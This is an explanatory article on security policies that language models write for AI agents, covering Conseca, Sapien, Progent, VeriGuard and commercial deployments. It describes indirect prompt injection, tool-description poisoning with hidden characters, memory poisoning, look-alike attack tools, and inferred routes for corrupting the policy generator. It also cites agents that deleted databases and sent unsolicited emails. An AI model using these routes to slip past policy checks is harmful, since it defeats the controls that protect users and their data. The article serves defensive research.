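# Manipulation and failure of security policies that language models write for AI agents

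## How a language model writes an agent's security policy

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The user types a request, and a control program passes it to the model with a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as `send_email(to, body)`. The program runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the model signals that the task is finished. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do personal assistants with access to someone's mailbox, calendar and bank account.

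The loop is weak because everything reaches the model as text, including the user's request and the body of a stranger's email. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act for the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model; the agent fetches the planted text while working. In its documentation for companies that run agents, Google Cloud describes a user who asks an agent to process new mail each morning. Someone then sends a message meant to make the agent copy all incoming mail to an outside address without telling the user.

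Agents also go wrong without an attacker. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, lists cases in which agents emptied a user's inbox and deleted production databases. In another case, a web-browsing agent reached a "not found" page, scraped the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

### Least privilege, and why one fixed policy fails

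Least privilege is an old principle in computer security that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, so that it can do only limited damage if it is hijacked or buggy. The usual way to apply it is to put a small piece of trusted code between the program and everything it can access. For an agent, this code is the enforcer, which checks each tool call against a policy, a set of rules specifying which calls the agent may make and with which arguments.

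A developer can write the policy for an ordinary program in advance because the program has one purpose, but a general-purpose agent is meant to do whatever its user asks. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a `send_money` tool. The agent has to call it to refund the person who sent the user money last week, but the same call would be theft if the user had only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy that permits `send_money` leaves every inbox summary open to theft, and one that forbids it blocks every refund.

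*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) reports an early experiment in which an agent on a Linux machine attempted 20 file and email tasks. Without any policy, it finished 14 on average. A fixed policy that blocked every action that changes anything let it finish none, since each task involved writing something. A fixed policy that blocked only deletion let it finish 12.2, but also let it forward mail because an employee's email told it to, when the user had asked for something else. Policies written separately for each task let it finish 12.0 and blocked the forwarding. The researchers made up the tasks themselves and ran them on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, so the pattern matters more than the figures.

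The other traditional remedy is to ask the user to confirm every risky step, but people tire of the prompts and start approving everything. The remaining option is to write a new policy for each request. It isn't practical to have a security expert do this for every task, such as summarizing an email, so a language model writes the policy.

### From request to enforcement

The policy generator is the model that writes the policy. Its job is separate from the acting agent's, though the same underlying model can do both, as it did in Tiffany and colleagues' tests. Published designs differ in detail but follow the same sequence of steps.

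The generator receives the request and the tool documentation, which gives each function's name, arguments and effect. Some designs add trusted context, which the developer lets the generator read on the assumption that attackers cannot write it. In Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, this context included the user's email addresses and the names of files and folders. The generator does not see email bodies or file contents.

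The model then writes the rules. Conseca's prototype produced three things for a tool: whether the agent may call it, a condition the arguments must meet, and a rationale in plain English. The enforcer refuses anything the rules do not allow. The developer can show the policy to the user for approval before work begins, or log it for a later audit.

The agent starts only after the policy is written. Each time it proposes a tool call, the enforcer checks the call against the policy and either allows it or refuses it and gives the reason, so that the agent can try something else. Conseca's prototype abandoned the task after up to ten refusals. Tool results go to the agent, which may obey any instructions planted in them, but the enforcer still checks its calls against a policy written before the agent read anything.

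Tiffany and colleagues compare this to a well-behaved conventional program, which uses its trusted command-line arguments to work out which privileges it needs, drops the rest, and only then starts to process data from the network.

A policy written before a task starts can't always include the details the task requires. For example, the recipient and amount of a refund are unknown until the agent has looked at the transactions. Some designs therefore update the policy as the task proceeds. Progent has a language model decide after a tool call whether to rewrite the rules, while Sapien reserves places in the original policy for rules to be added later. An update is a narrowing if it allows only calls that the old policy already allowed, and any other change is an expansion. The approver is the person, rule or model that decides whether an expansion takes effect.

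### A policy for summarising unread emails

Here is an invented policy for the request "summarise my unread emails", in the style of the one that Tsai and Bagdasarian print.

| Tool call | Rule | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| `list_emails(status)` | Allow if `status` is "unread" | The agent has to find the unread messages |
| `read_email(id)` | Allow | It has to open them to summarise them |
| `send_email(to, body)` | Block | The user did not ask to send anything |
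| `send_money(to, amount)` | Block | The task involves no payment |
| Any other tool | Block | The task does not need it |

Suppose one of the unread messages contains an injection telling the agent to forward the mailbox to an outsider, and the agent complies. It proposes a `send_email` call. The enforcer finds the rule, blocks the call and returns the rationale. If the agent rephrases the email or picks another recipient, the enforcer still blocks the call. It blocks payments and deletions in the same way.

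The policy still has gaps. A hijacked agent could read old messages as well as new ones, because the rule for `read_email` accepts any `id`. It would have no obvious way to send their contents to the attacker, though, because every outgoing tool is blocked. It could also give the user a false summary, which the enforcer would not check because the reply involves no tool call.

This is close to the easiest case, because the task needs no tool that could do harm. If the user had also asked the agent to answer the urgent messages, the policy would have to allow `send_email`, and security would depend entirely on how well the generator wrote the condition on that tool's arguments.

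### Deterministic enforcement, fallible policy

Accounts of these systems tend to combine two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that enforcement is deterministic. The enforcer is ordinary code, so it gives the same answer for the same call and policy, whatever an email says. Tsai and Bagdasarian call enforcement impervious to prompt injection for this reason. They are right about the enforcer, provided that the developer routes every tool call through it.

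The other claim, that the policy is good, depends on a language model correctly interpreting an English sentence. Deterministic enforcement doesn't improve the policy, because it applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one.

In an example printed by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a generated rule does not match its rationale. The task was to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The rule allowed `send_email` if the sender matched "alice", the recipient matched an address at work.com and the subject contained "urgent". According to the rationale, the recipient had to be one of the users on the work email list, but the rule does not check that list. Two more faults can be inferred from the printed code, though the paper does not discuss them. The condition uses a Python search that succeeds on a match anywhere in the string, so an address on another domain could pass if it contained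 the company's domain. A reply to an urgent message would also fail if the subject line did not include the word "urgent". Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, "perhaps automated", to check that rationales match rules.

An obvious objection to this approach is that it uses one unreliable language model to restrain another. Tiffany and colleagues answer it in two ways. The generator reads only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker has no channel to it. Its job is also much narrower than the agent's, because it translates one request into rules and doesn't have to stay on track over dozens of steps. The second answer seems fair, but it addresses only honest mistakes. Defence against an attacker depends entirely on keeping hostile text away from the generator, since Tiffany and colleagues explicitly do not assume that it can resist prompt injection.

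If hostile text does reach the generator, the attacker no longer needs to bypass the enforcer. The generator writes a rule that permits the theft, the agent proposes the theft, and the enforcer correctly allows it. Tiffany and colleagues write that "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all". For whoever investigates afterwards, it may be even worse than having no policy, because the log will show only permitted calls (again an inference, not a reported finding).

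### Where the pipeline can fail

The enforcer can have bugs like any other code, and a developer can forget to route some tool through it. The failures peculiar to model-written policies lie elsewhere:

1. Attacker-written text reaches the policy generator, for example inside a file name or an email address that the developer had classed as trusted context.
2. The user's request is vague or malicious, or it delegates the decision, as when the user tells the agent to do whatever is on a web page.
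3. The generator gets an ordinary request and writes rules that allow too much, such as access to a whole folder for a task that needs one file.
4. An update during the task widens the policy because of something the agent has just read.
5. The approver, who may be a tired user or another language model, accepts an expansion that the task did not need.
6. An attacker who knows how the defence works mounts an adaptive attack, one designed to beat that particular defence, and aims it at the generator.
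7. An attacker makes the policy too strict, so that the agent steals nothing but can't finish the user's task either.

### Benchmarks and the two measures

Researchers test these defences on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, most of which take an agent five turns or fewer, in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel and banking. Each setting also has its own attacker goals, which testers combine with the user tasks to see whether an injection can divert the agent from the user's task.

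The Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests agents in ten scenarios, including finance and e-commerce. Its attacks include both planting text in tool results and poisoning the agent's memory.

Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks that take dozens of turns. Its 32 applications, such as GitHub and Notion, provide more than 600 tools. The benchmark did not include attacker goals, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks for it. One changes a job candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation to hire.

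Results on all of them are summarized by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, and testers usually measure it without an attack. Neither number means much alone. For example, the policy that blocked every change in Tsai and Bagdasarian's experiment would have a very low attack success rate, but the agent under it got nothing done.

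The attack success rate can also make a weak policy look strong. In the standard test, the experimenters plant injections and count how often the agent carries them out, but a recent model will ignore many of them even without a policy. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent, and then asking whether the policy allows any sequence of tool calls that reaches the attacker's goal. An agent with no policy blocks 0% of attacks on this test by construction, however well its model resists injections in practice. A 5% attack success rate is therefore much harder to achieve on this test than with planted injections.

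Attack counts can also differ between papers. Tiffany and colleagues tested 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal on AgentDojo, including some that the benchmark leaves out because the user's task never involves anything an attacker could write.

### Deployments

Large companies now sell or ship parts of this pipeline. The product closest to the research is a setting in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which uses the Conseca name in its configuration file. The setting, which is off by default, has a language model generate security policies for tool use from the user's prompt. According to Google's one-line description, the model also enforces the policies, so the setting may lack the guarantee that comes from checks by ordinary code.

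According to a UMass Amherst notice, *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the Conseca design now serves as the semantic policy engine in Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's documentation describes an engine that intercepts each tool call the agent's model suggests and checks it against both the user's request and rules that administrators have written in plain English, for instance that the agent may not process refunds above $75 automatically. A call has to pass both checks, although administrators can turn off the check against the user's request.

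Google Cloud states that the engine has a language model evaluate the rules afresh for every call instead of translating them into a policy language. The engine keeps the research idea of judging an action by the user's purpose, but drops the deterministic enforcer. The judging model also reads the conversation history, which presumably exposes it to some of the same hostile text as the agent. A string comparison can't be manipulated by that text.

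*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026) announces a service that translates rules written in English into Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. A gateway between the agent and its tools deterministically checks every request against the resulting policies. It denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. AWS's security blog describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the language model "can't circumvent", but this claim is about enforcement and holds only for traffic that goes through the gateway.

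The AWS guide *Writing policies in natural language* shows how a rule that lets a refund agent process refunds under $500 becomes a few lines of Cedar. Much of the guide covers phrasings that convert badly, such as allowing transfers when the amount is "reasonable", and Amazon tells users to verify that the generated policy matches what they meant. Someone drafts these policies ahead of time for a whole class of work rather than for each task. This gives a person the chance to read the policy before any agent runs under it, but it brings back the problem of a fixed policy for an agent whose tasks vary. Users also have to create the policy from the generated draft themselves. According to the AWS reference page *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes drafts after seven days, and Amazon advises users to review them and create policies from them before then.

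## Attacker-written text that reaches the policy generator

Unlike Amazon's drafts, a policy that a model writes for each request usually has no human reader, so designs for these per-task policies control what the model reads instead. Conseca gives the model some facts about the user's files and contacts, while Sapien gives it only the request and the tool documentation. Both designs still leave an attacker some way to influence the policy.

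### How Conseca chooses what the generator reads

A developer adds Conseca to an agent by installing two hooks. The first has the generator write a policy when a request arrives, and the second has the enforcer check each action. In the prototype, these are the Python functions `set_policy(task, trusted_ctxt)` and `is_allowed(cmd, policy)`.

In Conseca, the developer decides which context is trusted. Acting as the developers of the prototype, Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted the email addresses, the tree of file and directory names, the current user's name, the date and time, the users' mail categories and the tool documentation. The generator's prompt also contains a few example policies that show the model what good output looks like.

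The generated policy might allow the delete command `rm` only on paths under `/tmp/`, on the grounds that organizing files should remove only temporary ones.

Conseca guarantees that no tool call runs outside the current policy. The guarantee depends on the developer installing the hooks correctly, and on the user's request, the trusted context and the generator all being trustworthy. Of these, the trusted context is the easiest for outsiders to write to.

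### What the planted email tested

The prototype's test machine had ten user accounts, each with folders of files and a mailbox of messages about work and family. All 20 tasks required some judgement, such as deciding which files were "important" enough to back up. The agent finished 14 tasks without a policy and, on average, two fewer with Conseca's policies, about the same as with the fixed policy that blocked only deletion.

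The unrestricted agent failed some tasks because four needed more than 100 actions and two were too complex for it. With Conseca, the agent failed more tasks because the policy refused steps that a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. The prototype's simple agent could not find a way around the refusal. The permissive fixed policy caused failures for the same reason, so most of the additional failures seem to come from having any such restriction rather than from having a model write the rules.

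The security test used the employee's email, which contained an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain address. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's paper gives the forwarding address as one at the company's own domain, but the slides they presented with it refer to an unknown "attacker" address. A policy that limits recipients to the company's domain would allow forwarding to the first address but not the second.

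In both versions, the planted text was in an email body, which the generator never reads, so the test showed that a misled agent can't get past a policy that the attacker had no part in writing. The test put no hostile text in a file name, a mail category or a tool's documentation, so it gives no evidence about how the generator behaves when its trusted context contains hostile text. It also used only one message.

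### More context, tighter rules, more ways in

Tsai and Bagdasarian note that more context lets the generator write a more accurate policy but also makes it more likely to read text an attacker wrote. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the team. A generator that can see the address list can allow only `myteam@work.com`. Without the list, the best it can do is allow any address at `work.com`, which lets a hijacked agent email everyone in the company. The list helps only if none of its entries contains text that could manipulate the generator.

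Limited context also prevents the generator from predicting actions that depend on data it can't see, for example when the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest two ways to enlarge the trusted context safely, which are to ask the user or to sanitize what tools return, for instance by restricting their output to a fixed language. Sanitizing is appealing because a date or an invoice number has no room for an instruction, unlike an email subject line. They have not built either, and their slides list "What is trusted context?" as an open question, with the source of a piece of text as one possible signal of whether to trust it.

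### Addresses, file names and labels

Email addresses look like data, but the standard formats allow long sequences of characters. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede that an address could in principle carry instructions, and say that a developer might reasonably trust addresses from a monitored domain. This works for a company directory, where an administrator creates each entry. It fails if the software builds its list from incoming mail, because then anyone can add an address by sending a message. (This and the other routes in this part are inferences from the prototype's design. The paper reports no attack along any of them.)

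File names are easier for an outsider to choose. Someone who emails an attachment picks its name, and most software keeps that name when it saves the file. The same is true of files from the web and folders that several people share. The prototype is particularly vulnerable because its email tool keeps messages in a `Mail` directory inside each user's home directory, and the generator reads the names in the directory tree. If the software takes any part of a stored file's name from the sender, a stranger's text reaches the generator without anyone opening the message.

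The agent itself can also write to the trusted context. The prototype's agent can create directories and files and put emails into categories, and the generator reads the names of all of these when the next task starts. Suppose a planted instruction hijacks the agent during a task whose policy lets it create files but not send anything out. The agent can still create a file with a name that the attacker chose, and the generator will read that name as trusted text when the user makes the next request. An attack that the enforcer contained in one task could therefore affect the policy for another.

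A developer can close some of these gaps with little effort, by leaving out folders that receive outside files or by giving the generator a fixed identifier in place of each name. The second fix makes the policy less precise, since an identifier doesn't show which file holds the tax return.

### Memory and project files

Many agents keep a memory of earlier sessions, and many coding assistants load an instruction file from the project they are working on. Conseca's trusted context includes neither, but a developer who wants tighter rules has a reason to add both. If the memory identifies the user's accountant, the generator could write a rule that allows sending a tax document only to that person. A project file might identify the directory that holds the build output.

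An agent's memory is a risk because the agent writes it partly from text that other people wrote. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, ran the memory-poisoning attacks from ASB against undefended agents and found success rates of 2.8% with GPT-4.1, 11.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. Instructions planted in tool results succeeded more often against the same four models, at 40.5% to 63.8%. These rates are for agents, so they do not show how often such attacks would mislead a policy generator, which reads the memory for a different purpose and has no tools to call.

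A project file deserves as much trust as the people who can change it. In a private repository, those people may be a few colleagues. In a public one, they include anyone whose contribution a maintainer accepts, perhaps without reading the instruction file closely. In a repository that the user has just downloaded, they are strangers. A developer who gives a project file to the policy generator lets everyone who can change that file influence the policy.

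### Sapien's condition: policy integrity

Tiffany and colleagues avoid most of these channels by giving the generator no addresses, file names or memories. Their aim, which they call a policy integrity "invariant", is for the generated policy to reflect the user's intent. They put "invariant" in quotation marks because the condition is informal and no program can check it.

This design also eases Conseca's trade-off. Sapien lets the generator write rules that refer to data the agent will find later, instead of showing it the address list. A refund policy can require the recipient to appear in last week's transactions without the generator seeing any of them. However, the generator has to guess what the data will look like. One policy looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked a legitimate step.

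Tiffany and colleagues claim that an attacker has no channel to the generator. Their claim depends on the assumptions that the request really comes from the user, that every tool call passes through the enforcer, and that the tools "behave as specified by their documentation".

That last assumption is too narrow to support the claim on its own. It concerns only whether a description is accurate, but a tool could do exactly what its documentation promises while the documentation also contains a sentence meant to influence any model that reads it. The paper deals with this case only through the broader assumption that the generator behaves properly as long as its inputs contain no malicious data. The claim is therefore consistent, but it assumes that tool documentation is trustworthy, and nothing in the design keeps hostile documentation out.

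The results also depend on this assumption, since the security tests treat the first policy as faithfully generated. Toolathlon's tools, about 600 in all, were benign benchmark tools, whereas a real assistant with that many tools would depend on many suppliers acting in good faith.

In Sapien, the generator writes its conditions as Python functions, and the enforcer executes them. Unless the developer confines that code, an attacker who controls what the generator writes could go beyond loosening a rule and make the enforcer run a program the attacker chose. This is again an inference from the published design. Conseca's patterns and Progent's rules carry much less of this risk because their enforcers only match them against arguments.

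### Tool descriptions from third parties

Developers once wrote most of an agent's tools themselves, but now they often connect the agent to tools that others publish. They usually do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside tools. An MCP server provides tools, each with a description in ordinary English. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), which proposes generating trusted descriptions as a defence, points out that the model can't see a tool's code and relies entirely on its description when choosing what to call. Security researchers call the abuse of these descriptions "tool poisoning".

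*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a typical attack. The user connects to a malicious server, or an attacker compromises a legitimate one. When the client starts up, it requests the list of tools, and the server returns tool definitions that contain hidden instructions. The client stores the definitions without validating them. Later, the user makes an ordinary request, and the model processes it together with the poisoned definitions.

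The last step matches how Sapien and Progent write a first policy. Their generators read only the request and the tool documentation. An attacker who controls a tool description doesn't have to wait for the agent to open an email, because the generator reads the description before the task begins.

Attackers have practical ways to plant a tool description. The benchmark *When the Manual Lies* (2026) assumes an attacker who publishes a tool in a public registry or compromises an open-source repository, and then changes only the tool's description. Its 32 test cases include unauthorized emails, file tampering and bypassing security checks. A human reviewer may miss the change. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attackers can hide text with invisible characters, so a person sees a harmless description in the interface while the model reads a longer one.

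Reviewing these descriptions once is also not enough, because they can change after a developer approves them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a common launch command that, with the "latest" tag, fetches the newest version of a server every time it runs. It also found that the applications that connect to MCP servers trust the descriptions blindly and enforce no policy on them.

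An attacker could corrupt a policy through a tool's description in several ways, the simplest being to lie about what the tool does. If a tool described as a currency converter also uploads the user's files, the generator will rely on the description and allow the tool for a task about prices. The enforcer will then allow the call, because it checks names and arguments and can't see what the function does.

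*MCP-38* lists poisoned tool descriptions that make a model prefer the attacker's tool to a legitimate one, or that put malicious values into a call's arguments. The policy generator makes a similar choice when it decides which tools the task needs, so the same bias could lead it to add the attacker's tool to the policy.

A poisoned tool's description may also affect the rules for other tools. *MCP-ITP* (2026) considers an agent connected to both a benign server and a malicious one. The application loads the poisoned tool's description into the agent's prompt beside those of the benign tools, where it can influence how the agent calls them. Similarly, a weather tool's description in a policy generator's prompt could lead the generator to loosen the condition on `send_email`. Blocking the weather tool would not prevent this, because the generator would already have read its description. The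 developer also has to remove the description from the generator's input.

These papers are about models that choose and call tools, so they do not show how often the same attacks would work against a policy generator. There is some reason to expect a generator to do better, because its prompt asks it to think about security and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* suggests that models are more cautious with tools that a server provides. But Tiffany and colleagues decline to rely on this kind of injection resistance.

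### Look-alike tools in the Agent Security Bench

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring what happens when tool text misleads the policy generator. Progent treats the set of available tools as trusted when it writes the first policy. The ASB benchmark breaks that assumption by giving the agent attack tools as well as legitimate ones. An instruction planted in a tool result is meant to make the agent call an attack tool. If the generator has left that tool out of the policy, the enforcer blocks the call.

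Without a defence, 70.3% of the attacks succeeded. With policies that a model wrote and updated, the success rate was 7.3% in the August 2025 version of the paper and 3.9% in the current one. The remaining attacks got through because the generator allowed some attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled what the task needed. Shi and colleagues also tried rules that a developer would write by hand to permit only trusted tools, and no attack succeeded under them.

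The look-alikes only had to seem relevant and did not have to give the generator any instructions, so a filter that searches tool descriptions for planted commands would have missed them.

The 3.9% figure is hard to generalize. The benchmark's designers made the attack tools to test agents, and an attacker who studied a particular task and imitated the tool it needs could presumably succeed more often. Progent also ran with an approver that accepted every expansion, so some of the successes may come from later updates rather than the first policy. All runs used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

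The hand-written rules achieved 0% because they relied on knowing which supplier provides each tool. The generator lacked that information, and a tool's name and description can't convey it. Shi and colleagues argue that the approach is practical because developers control which tools an agent has. That is true of a company's refund agent, but much less so of a personal assistant whose user can connect new servers at any time.

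Progent can combine a developer's fixed rules with a generated policy. The enforcer checks the fixed rules first, and the generated policy can't allow a call that they forbid. But if the fixed rules don't mention a call, the generated policy decides. A developer who only lists the trusted tools as allowed therefore hasn't blocked the others. The developer must forbid each untrusted tool by name or keep it out of the agent's tool set, and a tool added by a later server update won't have a rule yet.

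### Corrupting the facts instead of the policy

An attacker who has no influence on the rules may still influence the facts that the enforcer checks against them. Tiffany and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of influence. Their enforcer routinely handles hostile data, for instance when it compares a payment with a transaction record. They consider this safe because the check is fixed, so an attacker who plants data can't change its criteria.

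The distinction holds, but it doesn't make the facts harmless. Take the policy that lets the agent refund only someone who sent money last week. An attacker who sends the user one cent becomes such a person without touching the policy, and a hijacked agent may then pay him. How much he can get depends on how carefully the rule ties the amount to the sender. If it accepts any amount in the week's records, he could receive a sum that somebody else sent. If it demands the amount from his own payment, he gets his cent back. (The attack is invented.)

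VeriGuard shows how wide this second opening can be even when the policy itself is in good order. Its designers went to unusual lengths over the rules. A person states a security requirement in English, and a model turns it into a policy, which here is a Python function that returns "allow" or "deny", together with a list of the arguments that the function needs. This happens once, before the agent goes to work, and not for each request. The system then looks for ambiguities and settles them with the user or by its own default choices, and it generates and runs tests. Finally a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

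{C_pre} p {C_post}

where p is the policy function. The statement means that if the conditions C_pre hold when p starts, then the conditions C_post hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the verifier's error goes back to the model, which revises the code.

Another language model extracts the arguments at run time, and the proof does not establish whether they are true. Miculicich and colleagues explain that they use a model because an agent's data can be unstructured and code written to extract the arguments would make the system less flexible. The model receives the agent's prompt and output, along with any available context, and is instructed to combine information from all parts of the text. In their example, one email recipient comes from the user's request and another from an address that the agent looked up.

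Suppose the verified policy forbids mail to addresses outside the company. An attacker who can't alter the policy function may still be able to place text in the context that makes the extracting model output a company address as the recipient, while the agent's actual call uses an outside address. The function would then return "allow", and its proof would still be valid. This example is inferred from the design and is not a reported attack, but Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that combining model-extracted arguments with fixed code may not be enough against sophisticated attacks.

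On ASB, VeriGuard cut attack success to 0.0% with all four models, from averages of between about 50% and 64% without a defence. But a much simpler guardrail, which just asks a model whether an action complies with the policy, also reached 0.0% in every case. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models have largely solved the detection of simple violations. VeriGuard did improve utility. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the guardrail. Since the simple guardrail also stops all of these attacks, the benchmark can't show how VeriGuard would fare against an attack aimed at its extracting model.

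VeriGuard's perfect score on another benchmark, EICU-AC, calls for the same care. EICU-AC tests an agent that answers questions about hospital databases and must refuse when the user's role doesn't permit access to the data. VeriGuard classified every case correctly with each of the three models tested. However, the policy's decision depends on the role, which the extracting model has to read from text. If that text had contained a false role, even a flawless rule would have given the wrong person access. The benchmark measures whether the system applies the access rules, and its description doesn't mention false roles.

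When a tool call has separate fields for its arguments, the simplest protection is to take the values from those fields, as Conseca, Progent and Sapien do. For an email, the enforcer then checks the same address that the mail tool will use. A model is needed only for questions whose answers aren't in any field, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Sapien allows such questions but gives the judging model only the texts it has to compare, and the model's answer can only add to the restrictions that ordinary code enforces. If an attacker fools that model, the agent may send a misleading summary, but only to the recipient that the policy names.

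## Vague, malicious and delegating user requests

All of these designs trust the user's request, even when they keep outside text away from the policy generator. Tsai and Bagdasarian list direct user input among the things Conseca relies on. For Progent, Shi and colleagues assume that an attacker may control anything a tool returns, but that the user, and therefore the request, is benign. Tiffany and colleagues assume that nobody has taken over the user's session, and write that Sapien "does not vet or second-guess the task prompt".

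This limits what each system can guarantee. Conseca's guarantee is relative to the current policy, so it doesn't cover a harmful call that the request led the generator to allow. Progent guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, but the first policy may already allow far too many. Sapien aims for a policy that reflects what the user asked for, so a user who names the wrong file will lose it. Tiffany and colleagues also note that some requested actions, such as a large transfer, may deserve a second check. They leave that check to a separate confirmation step, because it depends on whether the action can be undone and how much risk the user accepts, and neither can be determined from the prompt.

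### Vague requests

A vague request tends to produce a broad policy, because the generator has to allow every plausible reading or risk blocking the one the user meant. One of the 20 tasks in the Conseca experiment was to back up important files by email. The request doesn't specify which files are important or where to send them. The table uses invented rules to compare four ways of handling it.

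| Response | What the `send_email` rule allows | What a hijacked agent could do | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess widely | Any file to any address | Send every file to the attacker | A backup |
| Guess narrowly | Files in Documents, to the user's own address | Fill the user's mailbox | A backup, perhaps without the photos |
| Ask | The folders and address that the user names | Send those files to that address | A full backup, after one question |
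| Deny | Nothing | Send nothing | A list of files to send by hand |

The narrow guess works well here because the missing detail has a likely and harmless reading. People who back up files by email usually send them to themselves, and if the guess about folders is wrong, the user only has to ask again.

Other requests have no safe default. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains emails from two different Bobs. Sapien would allow a reply to either, so an attacker who writes under the name Bob could receive an answer meant for someone else. A question would settle the matter, but Sapien's generator can't tell that it needs to ask, because it never sees the inbox. Ordinary code could search the mailbox and show the user the matches whenever there is more than one. (This remedy is an inference. Tiffany and colleagues suggest, as future work, that Sapien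 detect underspecified requests and ask the user before it generates a policy.)

Their other example, "handle my inbox", is vague even without knowing what is in the mailbox, because the user hasn't specified an action. The agent could do anything from archiving a newsletter to forwarding a contract. If the generator asks whether the agent may send or delete anything and the user says no, an attacker loses most of what they could exploit. Allowing only reading and sorting without asking the user is just as safe, but the user may have wanted the agent to send replies.

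*LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, has a reasonable rule for when an agent should ask for confirmation. In some of its test cases, a busy, non-technical user gives a very short instruction with several possible meanings. The agent is supposed to stop and ask if the choice between them could affect security or cost money.

*ClawGuard* (2026) builds a similar preference into the policy generator. A model reads the user's task and lists the network domains, file paths and tools that the agent may use. It also writes a queue of command types, such as file deletion, that the user must review before they run. The prompt instructs the model to prefer the queue when it is unsure whether the task needs a permission. The user therefore gets questions only about specific commands that the agent attempts. The design still depends on the model noticing the ambiguity,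 because a model that confidently misreads the request will allow the action.

Some developers may prefer to tell the agent to stay within the request. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that do more than their users authorized, includes several such prompts. One lists the only tools the agent may use, and another tells it to ask a clarifying question if the request doesn't make clear which tools to use. These prompts are meant for an over-eager agent that still follows its instructions. The tool list resembles a policy, but no enforcer checks the agent's actions against it, so a hijacked agent can ignore it.

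There is some evidence that loosely worded tasks help attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) sorts benchmark tasks by how much the user leaves open. In a "fully-specified" task, the user gives the action and its details. In a "param-open" task, the user names the action but the agent finds the details in what it reads, as when it pays an invoice. In an "action-open" task, the user names no action and defers to whatever the content says. Injections succeeded much more often on action-open tasks than on the other two types. The experiments covered ten very different defences, so they don't show how much of this gap comes from wide policies.

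Ma and colleagues also cite another team's finding that having to clarify an ambiguity makes an agent much more susceptible to injection. It therefore seems safer for the policy generator to ask its questions before the agent opens anything that could contain injected text.

Progent's results provide little evidence about how it handles vague requests. Shi and colleagues found that a policy written at the start and never updated blocks most attacks, which they attribute partly to the clearly defined goals of many benchmark tasks. They acknowledge that an ambiguous task may lead to a policy that allows more than necessary. As evidence that Progent still helps users who make mistakes, they cite a test with a simulated user who approves every policy update, which is a different mistake from wording a request badly.

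### Malicious requests

Tiffany and colleagues leave openly harmful requests, such as drafting a scam email, to the model's safety training and to content moderation. These defenses can easily miss an ordinary request from someone who shouldn't be making it. For example, an intern might ask a company's office assistant, which can open every shared folder, to summarize the managers' salaries. The generator could write a narrow policy that allows the agent to read only the payroll file, and under that policy the enforcer would let the agent read the salaries.

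Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad permissions that uses them for someone who has few. The problem affects any agent that serves people who don't own everything it can reach. For example, a shop's customers may ask its refund agent about other people's orders. A personal assistant that only its owner can use largely avoids the problem. Asking the user clarifying questions doesn't help, because the attacker is the one answering them.

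A well-meaning user can also submit a hostile request by pasting text into it. For example, a user might paste in a long email thread that contains an injection and ask for a reply. The prompt still comes from the user, as Sapien's threat model requires, but an outsider wrote part of it. The policy generator reads the entire prompt, so the injection reaches the one model that these designs try to isolate. An interface could reduce the risk by giving the generator only the words the user typed and keeping pasted text in a separate block, which the agent would read as data.

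The same thing can happen when one agent gives work to another. If each agent has its own policy, a coordinating agent writes the request from which the generator derives the policy for a sub-agent. The coordinator may have read hostile text by then. Shi and colleagues note that Progent can work with a separate policy for each sub-agent, but in their own multi-agent test they used a single policy for the whole system, which avoids this problem. (Both routes are inferences from the designs and not reported attacks.)

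Published attack success rates don't cover vague, malicious or delegating user requests. Shi et al. and Ma et al. both place the attack in data the agent reads and treat the user as trusted.

### A fixed ceiling over the generated rules

The usual defense against a malicious request is a set of rules that a person writes in advance to limit what any generated policy can allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine Conseca's generated policies with expert-written ones, and with user confirmation for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door.

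Progent calls its fixed rules "generic policies". Organizations can use them to impose data-governance rules on every task, developers can use them to restrict sensitive tools, and users can use them to protect personal data. In the payroll example, a generic policy that forbids opening the payroll folder would stop the intern however he worded the request.

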